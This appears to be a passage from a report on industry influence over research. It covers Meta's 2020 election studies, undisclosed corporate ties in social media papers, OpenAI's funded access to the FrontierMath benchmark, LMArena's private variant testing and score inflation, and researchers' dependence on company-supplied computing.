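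This is a good reason not to compare lists of "significant" benefits and harms across Meta's publications, but it is weak evidence that Meta influenced the 2020 studies, because correcting for many outcomes is normal practice and the academics had the final say on the analysis. The argument about duration is stronger. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect any harm from social media to build up over years, so a few weeks away from a platform may not undo it. Wagner also thought an election campaign was about the least likely time to find a fall in polarization. He would have liked the experiments to begin nearly two years earlier, but the opportunity came only in the spring of 2020.

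The project also published findings that Meta had little reason to like. One of the first four papers examined political news on Facebook across 208 million US users. According to Iyer's summary, liberal and conservative audiences were already separated in the news they could have seen, more separated in what they did see, and still more in what they clicked on or shared. Both the ranking and users' own choices contributed. Some of the academics were also longtime critics of Meta. Together, these facts are fairly good evidence that Meta did not control the conclusions.

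### What a funding check would have found

The academics would have passed a check on who paid them for this work, but not one that covered their whole careers. In the disclosures for the political advertising paper, six of the academics, including Stroud and Tucker, list direct research funding from Meta, and Stroud also lists paid consulting for the company. A check on the project's funding would have shown that Meta paid for most of the research, which is why Wagner said the project failed his first criterion for independence.

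None of these checks would have revealed that Meta could refuse an experiment or change the control group's feed. The chronological feed paper lists 29 authors, 12 of them from Meta, so the personnel overlap was plain, but an author list does not show what powers each person had. The best sign was that the academics could not run an experiment or analyse individual users' data without systems that Meta owned and could withdraw, a dependence similar to compute dependence.

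Meta therefore had structural control over what the team could study, but not over what it concluded. This judgement applies only to the project, not to the academics' other research or their universities. Meta may have had legitimate reasons to refuse to build new features for an experiment, but its refusal still limited what the researchers could find out.

Researchers can avoid some of this dependence by working without the platform. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports a 2024 experiment in which reordering the feeds of people who used X through its website changed how they felt about the other party. With 1,256 participants over ten days, it was much smaller and shorter than the Facebook experiments, but the researchers could test a feed of their own design, which Meta had not allowed. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments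 on Social Media* (2025), which introduces Tucker and a colleague's commentary on the experiment, notes that experiments of this kind generally need the platform's cooperation and rarely get it. A legal right to data, such as the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, would let researchers analyse that data but not change a feed.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Staffing the 2020 project with leading academics who had no ties to the industry would have been difficult. In their 2026 study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals for research on social media and found 295 papers by 1,210 authors. For each author, they looked for years in which that person had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received funding from one of them, or published with its staff. A tie counted if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which ranged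 from three years at Nature to five at Science. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand against a second source.

About half the papers in this study had such a tie, and most of those did not mention it. Declaring no competing interests was not much more reliable than making no declaration. Of the 227 papers that declared none, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. Only 21% of authors had a tie, but those who had published six or more of the papers almost always did. Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention as the rest, but the study could not determine why.

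Editors and reviewers had industry ties as well. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified the academic editors of 167 papers and found that 35% of the papers had an editor with a recent industry tie. None of the published papers disclosed this. Editors with ties handled work by their own recent co-authors in 11% of the papers they oversaw, while the researchers found no such case among the other editors. About 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named also had recent ties. Assuming that anonymous reviewers are similar, the researchers estimate that 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer.

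The most common kind of tie behind that figure was a past collaboration, so a single paper written with a Google employee could count as a tie for a later study of Twitter. This rule is sensible for disclosure, because research on one platform can affect its competitors, but it is far too broad as a test of influence, let alone control. All 17 academics in the 2020 project acquired a tie by publishing with Meta's staff, whatever they had done to protect their independence. The figure may still undercount ties, because public records miss so many of them.

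Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose that a research centre to which two of them belong has received money and computing credits from Microsoft. They suggest that independent authors replace the standard line about competing interests with a specific statement that they have not been funded by, worked for or collaborated with any social media company.

Such statements would help readers find researchers without ties, but they would not have exposed the problem with the chronological feed experiment, whose named authors included Meta employees. Readers needed to know that the feed had changed. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to consistently disclose major changes to their algorithms, so that researchers can check whether a company altered its product during a study.

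## Two benchmark makers: Epoch AI and LMArena

Meta changed its product during an experiment, whereas an AI developer that sees a test early can fit its model to the questions beforehand. Two organisations that run widely quoted tests of AI models have given some developers this kind of advantage. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, built a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for and could read. LMArena, a ranking of chatbots that began at the University of California, Berkeley, let developers enter several unreleased versions of a model and published a score only for the version the developer released.

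### What early access is worth

Benchmark scores matter to companies because few buyers can measure a model's abilities themselves. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) notes that scores appear in press releases and regulatory filings. Investors and journalists also rely on them, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared successive versions of the announcement. Astra's score on one benchmark had risen from 98.6% in the draft for journalists to 99.99%, and a score for a rival model from Anthropic had dropped from 87.8% to 78% in three hours, then risen to 83%. OpenAI called such adjustments normal and said the benchmark's maker had measured 99.9% in its own test.

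A developer that has the questions can train its model on them, so that the model memorizes answers instead of working them out. It can also test many experimental versions of the model on the questions, without training on them, and keep whichever changes raise the score. Esposito and Zhang write a score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the model's real quality, ξ is any systematic error, and ε is random noise, which matters less as the benchmark's validity, B, rises. Both uses of the questions increase ξ.

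If every developer had seen the questions, all the scores would be too high, but the order of the models might still be roughly right. If only one developer had seen them, its model could beat an equally good rival.

### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Epoch introduced its benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss problems by email or put them into shared online editors. Ars Technica reported that the questions stayed unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

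On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Most rival models had scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch had not mentioned OpenAI in the first four versions of its paper on the benchmark, but thanked the company for its support in a fifth version, dated the day of the announcement.

A contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this the following month and said that many contributors had not known. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing who the funder was or that it had access to much of the data. He wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder and that "our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work."

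Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could read the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising.
- Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
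- Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It had asked before the November launch and got an answer only ahead of the o3 announcement.
- The agreement did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch had told some of them, but not systematically.

The contract therefore gave OpenAI a narrow form of publication control, since the company decided when the public could learn of its role. For six weeks the benchmark's acknowledgements did not mention OpenAI, and the company could announce a record score on a test that most readers thought no developer had seen.

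The amount OpenAI paid is still not public. A commenter on the contractor's post used job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. Epoch's largest listed donation in 2024 was $4.1 million, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. If Epoch had no other income that year and OpenAI paid exactly the estimated cost, OpenAI's share of Epoch's funding was between 9% and 33%. That range runs from just below the 10% to 15% that other professions treat as worrying to far above it, so the estimated share is weak evidence either way, and the terms of the contract are more informative.

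### An unwritten promise

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train on the problems. Readers urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. A mathematician who had contributed doubted that this would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept its word, and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing. Another reader thought a written promise would still help, because a company that broke it would face a bigger legal risk if an employee exposed the breach.

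The promise also didn't cover using the questions to test models during development. Several readers worried more about this than about training, because a developer that can run a hard benchmark whenever it likes can find out which design changes work while a model is still small and cheap to alter. A rival that gets one score from Epoch after finishing its model learns only how well the model did. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

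No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. Besiroglu's reply had given the impression that such a set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it.

The economist Paul Romer objected that the planned set would still be inadequate, because OpenAI would own the problems and see their statements (Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). He had a point. Withholding the solutions makes cheating more expensive, but a company with OpenAI's budget could easily pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems. Tier 4, a later extension of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI also commissioned, came closer to what Romer wanted, because OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions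 for 20 of them.

### Epoch's test of the released o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch published its own result of about 10%, well under half the figure in OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI may not have misled anyone. When Mark Chen, its chief research officer, presented the December score, he said the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology. This means the model had a great deal of computing power to work on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana.

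Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better supporting software around the model, or more computing power. It also tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The difference in problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, and if all 180 were still in the larger set, o3 would have scored 16% there even if it had failed every new problem. ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports a similar drop on the foundation's own set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. The released o3 scored between 41% and 53%, well below a December preview version that had used much more computing power.

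Epoch's publication of the lower score counts against the idea that OpenAI controlled its conclusions. The result embarrassed OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark and had no power under the contract to stop publication. The evidence is not overwhelming, because Epoch had good reason to show its independence after the recent damage to its reputation, and OpenAI had already published a similar figure itself. There is further evidence from July 2025, when xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and reported a score of 2% on Tier 4, though technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems and may have lowered the score.

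OpenAI therefore had structural control over when Epoch could name it and who else could see the problems, but apparently not over the results. An observer in November 2024 who looked at funding share, personnel overlap and published findings would not have detected this control.

### Checking for an unfair advantage

If OpenAI's models learned the answers, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-back problems. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the original part of the benchmark, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4.

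| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as "no evidence of over-fitting". In Tiers 1–3, the difference is reversed. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither difference is statistically significant for GPT-5.4 Pro.

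However, the check for Tiers 1–3 is not very sensitive. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, chance would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in five, and a standard test would detect a real advantage four times out of five only if it were around 21 points or more. The comparison also assumes that the two groups are equally hard. The large gap in Tier 4 suggests that the held-back problems there may be easier, which would hide a modest advantage gained from seeing the others. Running a rival company's model on both groups would help, because if difficulty were the only cause of the gap, a model whose developer had seen none of the problems should show the same gap.

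Early access may not have been the benchmark's largest source of error. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Keeping the problems secret helps keep them out of training data, but it also means few people can read them and notice mistakes.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. Epoch has also built a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can verify (Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*). These problems have no answer key to leak, but a developer that saw them first would still have a head start.

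### Epoch's money and rules today

Epoch now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements, and to tell contributors about them before they take part. It states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of it.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. It also names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as past or present clients, and gives the subject of each project but not the price. Two of the OpenAI projects date from 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. Before accepting such work, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. A diversified portfolio gives it little reason to favour one developer over another, but ties part of its savings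 to the success of the industry it measures.

These disclosures would have prevented most of the trouble in 2024. A reader who knows that OpenAI has the solutions can give more weight to the held-back problems, and a mathematician who objects to OpenAI's access can decline to write problems for the benchmark.

### How LMArena turns votes into a ranking

LMArena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project funded by grants and donations. A user types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Users keep asking new questions, so there is no fixed list that a developer could obtain in advance.

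The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports rankings. Only the difference between two scores matters. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of them. The method assumes that each published score is an unbiased estimate of how good the model is.

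Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers' private tests broke this assumption. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected a sample of current votes, which let them identify unreleased models that companies were testing under false names.

In the first three months of 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had 16 more from Meta. They found none from universities. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

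Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and whose models had been on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that their own model appeared in few votes. The rivalry is a reason to check their figures, just as Oracle's funding was a reason to check the Campaign for Accountability's. Other people can do this because much of the data is public.

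### How the best of several scores misleads

The problem arises even if a company's variants are identical. Suppose a company enters ten copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. After about 1,200 votes each, luck would typically move a copy's measured score up or down by about 10 points, assuming evenly matched opponents and no ties. If the company publishes only the highest of the ten scores, it can expect to report about 1,215.

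| Identical copies tested | Expected best score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,215 | 15 |
| 27 | 1,220 | 20 |
| 50 | 1,222 | 22 |

The first few extra copies add the most. Going from 27 to 50 gains only 2 points.

Suppose a rival's model is better, with a true score of 1,210, but the rival enters only one copy. If the weaker model's maker also enters one, its model will finish ahead 24% of the time. If it can enter ten copies and choose the best result, this rises to 68%.

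Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, formerly LMArena, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence that the copies differed (Arena). That is correct, but it supports the study's argument, because chance alone moved the same model past four competitors.

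The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Summarizing their simulation, Singh and colleagues report a gain of around 100 points from testing ten variants, but elsewhere they put it at about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the variants are identical copies, Arena's estimate is much closer to correct. The method behind the table gives about 14 points for identical copies with the same numbers of tests and votes, and ten copies would gain 100 points by luck alone only if each had received around 30 votes.

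Real variants differ, however. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may again have been luck, but if one version was better, choosing it produced a real improvement. Arena regards this as a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also points out that inflation from luck shrinks as the released model collects new votes. If the ranking counts old and new votes together, the inflation halves once there are as many new votes as old ones.

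Neither reply fully addresses the advantage over companies that test only one version. The early score is also the one journalists see at launch. The version that wins the most votes on the site may also differ from the one the public gets. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model reached second place with a variant "optimized for conversationality" that ordinary users could not obtain, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

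### Unequal shares of the data

Private testing also gives a developer more of the users' questions, because a company that runs its own model for the site receives every question put to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

Arena's choices about which models to show contributed to the imbalance. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while no model from Reka, a small startup, appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer good answers. This policy is reasonable for a website, but it gives the top-ranked companies the most data to help them keep their position.

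To test how useful the leaderboard data were, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model on different mixtures of data. The version trained without leaderboard data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from questions similar to the leaderboard's. The version trained on a mixture with 70% leaderboard data won 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks, which suggests that it had learned to do well on this kind of test more than it had improved in general. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. Arena is right about that, but the experiment still makes it likely that the data are valuable.

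Part of the disagreement about shares comes from different definitions. Arena disputes a figure of 8.8% for open models and gives 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. They report another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, which brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

### Whether Meta had a privilege

Arena denies that it favoured large companies. It says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also stresses that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this answer disappointing (Willison), because a company can release whichever variant scored highest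 and leave the other scores unpublished.

Cohere's nine tests are good evidence against a secret list of favoured companies. But Meta ran 43 on the same terms, and if few developers know they may test multiple variants, access can be nearly as unequal as if only some were allowed to. Arena partly concedes this in its response, where it promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that every provider may do so.

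It also promised to mark retired models clearly. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing in votes, while the official list of retired models had only 47. Finally, Arena said that if a model's maker had tested more than ten variants at the same time, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. This threshold is rather generous, because a company that tested exactly ten identical copies, with 2,000 votes each, could still expect to gain about 12 points without getting the label.

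### A company that ranks its customers

LMArena had become a startup by May 2025, when it raised $100 million. In September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. The customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led the $150 million round that Roof and Drew describe, in January 2026, according to LMArena (2026).

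By June the service's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in December (The Next Web, 2026). In October the company, now called Arena, raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Customers pay according to how much testing they use. The investment research firm Sacra infers from the rapid growth that the early revenue came from a few large customers, including the leading AI developers, but Arena has not published any customer's share of revenue.

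Arena's customers are rivals, which protects the order of the ranking to some extent. If Arena moved Google's model up as a favour, it would move OpenAI's down, and OpenAI is also a customer. The rules are more vulnerable to industry influence, because all the large developers benefit from private testing and from keeping poor scores unpublished. Universities and small startups, which would gain most from stricter rules, bring in little or no money.

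No known agreement lets one company decide what Arena publishes, so the evidence supports influence rather than structural control. A stronger test would be whether Arena would make a change that its biggest customers opposed, such as permanently publishing the score of every submitted variant, the first recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

### Equal access and disclosed access

Equal access and disclosure solve different problems. In the invented example, if both companies test ten copies, the weaker model finishes ahead only 11% of the time, less often than when each tests one. Both scores are then about 15 points too high, but the order is more reliable because the best of ten results varies less than a single result. This works only if both companies have the resources to run ten tests, and no universities took part in the private testing, which suggests that many developers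 would not use equal access.

Disclosure helps even when access is unequal. If Arena reported that a model was the best of 27 variants and how many votes each had received, readers could estimate the inflation and subtract it. With FrontierMath, they can already look at scores on the held-back problems separately. Readers can't make either correction while the access is secret, so OpenAI's hidden access in 2024 was worse than the same access is now.

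Publishing all the questions would be open and treat developers equally, but every developer could then train on them. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions secret and making the procedures public, including who oversees the benchmark. In a computer simulation of AI companies and their customers, however, Dave and colleagues found that private benchmarks brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction in most cases but moved them further away in a few.

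Besides disclosure, Singh and colleagues propose limiting each company to about three private variants at a time. Publishing every score would reveal the weaknesses of products that developers never meant to sell, and some developers might stop testing in public. Publishing only the number of variants would reveal much less, and readers could still judge how much luck might have gone into the winning score.

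## Computing power and models that companies supply

When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, it also supplied computing credits. Many academic groups get no money from a company but receive credits, machine time or free use of a model. Similarly, the academics in Meta's election studies took no pay but relied on Meta's servers. A supplier's power over such a group depends on how quickly it can withdraw this support and what the researchers could use instead.

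### What a company can withdraw

| What the company supplies | How the supply can end | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time on its machines | An award runs out, often after 12 months, or the company stops offering time | Rented machines or a public supercomputer |
| Credits for using its models | The credits expire and the company turns down a new application | Paying the normal price |
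| Access to a closed model | The company suspends the account, possibly at once, or retires the model | None, if the researchers are studying that particular model |
| Models and datasets that anyone can download | The company stops releasing new versions, but existing copies still work | Another organisation's release, or training a new model |

The cost of replacing computing time varies widely. Sunbird AI's study of speech recognition used about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample application for 50,000 GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the first would cost about $40 and the second $100,000.

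Credits can be cheaper to replace. Another of Michael and Middelkoop's examples is an online research service that expected to send OpenAI's GPT-4o model 50 million tokens (pieces of text) a month and receive 75 million back. At $5 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, the service would cost $1,375 a month, or $16,500 a year. The amount requested in the example is $16,000 because of a small arithmetic error. Many university departments could pay that much, so a company that refused to renew the credits might only delay the work. But if the company closed the account, the department could not study GPT-4o even if it had the money.

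Downloadable models give their makers the least power over existing work, but training a substitute is expensive. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) cite a 2020 estimate that put the cost of training one language model, of a size they already considered modest, at well over $1.3 million.

### The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers computing power, data and models for work on AI. The National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot does not fund the research, so applicants need other funding for staff and expenses, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A project can therefore list only government funding while running on Microsoft's cloud.

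Government agencies and private partners both contribute. NSF describes what the partners committed during the pilot, including:

| Donor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, and access to leading models |
| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 research projects |
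| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, and up to $250,000 in model access for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Use of its Claude model for 10 researchers working on climate change |

Seven partners gave dollar values for their contributions, totaling about $57 million. NVIDIA and Microsoft account for 87% of that. The true concentration is uncertain because the donors set these values themselves and several large contributions have no stated value.

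Some donors also chose the topics. OpenAI's credits were for research that could well produce criticism of its models, but researchers could not have used Anthropic's contribution, as NSF describes it, to test Claude for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic has a separate programme for outside researchers, so this restriction has at most a mild influence on the research agenda. Donors can also benefit. According to NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*, the company will use insights from researchers on its platform to improve its technology.

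### Who decides which projects get computing time

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pilot allocates resources. Applicants send a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. A committee that includes a representative of every resource provider then matches the successful projects to resources. Projects have 12 months to use them and must make their results openly available.

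Peer review gives researchers some protection, because a donor does not pick the winners alone. But a company's representative can still learn that a group plans to study the company's products. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask for their proposals to be hidden from the private partners. That option does not help researchers who need credits to test a donor's closed model, and a company would have the strongest motive to interfere with those projects. It therefore matters whether a representative can refuse a project, but Dahan and colleagues do not address this.

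The donated computing has been less dependable than the public machines. NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud were all "on pause" in September 2025 and still were in January 2026. Neither set of training slides gives a reason, but the most likely one is that the donations had run out. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* had warned applicants that resources might disappear as projects used up the contributions. There is no sign that any of the three companies was punishing critics.

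Researchers could still apply for time at five federally supported centres with a total of 1,360 NVIDIA H100 and Grace Hopper chips, although other government programmes also used some of these machines. These were NVIDIA products too, but a company has much less power over how people use chips it has sold than over how they use computing time it lends.

### A permanent office without its own computers

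The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making NAIRR a permanent part of its research infrastructure, GovExec (2026) reported in September. By then, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private-sector partners, according to NSF. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) says it will receive $35 million over five years to run a new operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

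That money, about $7 million a year, pays for coordination, training and a shared website. The operations centre will not buy computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for bids. A permanent office makes it easier for researchers to replace a supplier that leaves, but it cannot make any donor stay. No law establishes NAIRR yet, though MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to do so earlier in 2026.

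### African evaluators and the PAAI framework

American academics who lose a company's support can at least apply for time on a public supercomputer. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations figure that only 5% of people working in AI in Africa have enough computing power. They searched more than 200 sources and selected 12 projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI, or ways of testing it, in connection with African languages, institutions or users.

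They assessed each project with a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence:

- **Power** has two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, funding and access to models.
- **Access** covers the terms of supply, such as who is eligible, how long the support lasts and whether it is renewable.
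- **Adequacy** is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the AI.
- **Independence** is whether the evaluators can choose their targets, publish and keep going without anyone else's approval.

Three researchers coded every project separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They relied on public documents, so they could not see private contracts.

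African teams had full design authority in six of the projects that tested models. Only two of the six, Sunbird's and a South African university project called SAfriSenti, also controlled their infrastructure, and only those two reached "high" independence. SAfriSenti did this with university computers, paid cloud services, volunteers and no dedicated funding. A small project can therefore avoid company donations, though relying on volunteers limited how much data the team could label.

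The other four teams reached "partial" independence. One built IrokoBench, a set of language tests, with support from five separate short-term sources, including OpenAI and Google programmes. Another made Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits for Uhura and employed several of its co-authors, so the team relied on OpenAI for computing power and shared staff with it while testing its models. This would look worse to an outsider than LAION's ties. Yet the African research community Masakhane designed the benchmark and published it independently, and Adan and colleagues report no interference by OpenAI.

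The clearest criticism of a company in the sample came from a team that used none of that company's resources. Kenyan researchers argued that HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, neglected tropical diseases and relied too heavily on expert opinion. They needed only public documents to make this argument, but could not run the alternative they proposed without computing power and models they did not control. The case shows that some criticism requires no access to such resources, though building and running a better test usually does. One case cannot show that dependence keeps other teams quiet.

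### Permanent staff and multiyear mandates

All 12 projects ran on time-limited resources. None documented a lasting arrangement that combined dedicated computing, a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate to assess AI systems used in Africa. Kenya's AI Safety Institute came closest, with the team and the mandate but no dedicated computing on the public record.

The gap affected what Kenya could do in a joint testing exercise in July 2025. Its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they had no documented right to rerun the tests.

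Adan and colleagues coded the roles of all ten member institutes in three such exercises and found no record of Canada running a model either, so poverty is not the whole explanation. The documents do not show whether the two countries chose this division of work. Lack of hardware is not always the obstacle. A University of Barcelona team used a single consumer graphics card to study ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, but did all the analysis in Spain.

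Short projects matter for control because companies replace their models often. A team with one year of credits can publish a damaging result, but it has to apply again to test the next version. None of the company programmes that Adan and colleagues examined offers long-term access that renews automatically, and none publicly states its rules on what researchers may publish. A company that disliked the first result could reject the next application without withdrawing any existing support, and the researchers might never learn whether they were rejected for their criticism or because another proposal was better.

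### Models and datasets built by companies

Academic dependence on industry's computing power goes back at least to 2012, when researchers showed that GPUs could train much better image-recognition models. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) estimated the effect of that breakthrough by comparing AI conferences with other computer science conferences, using 171,394 papers from 57 conferences. They estimated that large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than they would have without the breakthrough, and that the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published an estimated 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of this gap to unequal computing power, though large firms were also hiring many professors at the time.

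Aitken and colleagues measured how much research papers depended on what companies had already built. They took a random sample of 100 papers from the main programme of the EMNLP conference in 2022 and recorded the datasets and pretrained models used in each paper, along with the earlier results it was meant to beat. They counted a cited work as industrial if at least one author listed a company affiliation.

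The researchers found that 87 of the 100 papers used at least one pre-trained model, and that industry had produced nearly all of these models. Among the cited works from 2022, companies were involved in more than half of every type recorded. Only 13.3% of that year's papers in the field's main archive had a company author, so the researchers concluded that companies' share of important citations was over three times the expected share.

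The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Papers cite the most successful earlier work, which is more likely to appear at leading conferences, and 44% of the sampled EMNLP papers had a company author. Bosten and Kleinberg's newer and larger count put the share for the whole field at 36% in 2022. A share of just over half is about 1.4 times that baseline. The 87 papers still clearly show reliance on company models, whatever the right baseline for citations. Bosten and Kleinberg's data run to 2024, but they count authors, so they do not show whether this reliance has grown.

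Aitken and colleagues state that their results do not prove corporate capture. They write that proving it would require showing that researchers would have asked different questions or discussed their results differently if they had not relied on industry. They suggest comparing periods or branches of the field with more and less industry involvement.

### When dependence is evidence of control

Reliance on company models is too common to single out captured researchers, just as professors' financial ties to industry were.

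A more useful test is whether the supplier is also the company under study. A hospital team that analyses scans with Microsoft's credits has little reason to fear Microsoft's reaction to its findings. A team that uses OpenAI's credits to look for faults in OpenAI's models has more reason to fear OpenAI's reaction, especially if the team cannot pay the normal price.

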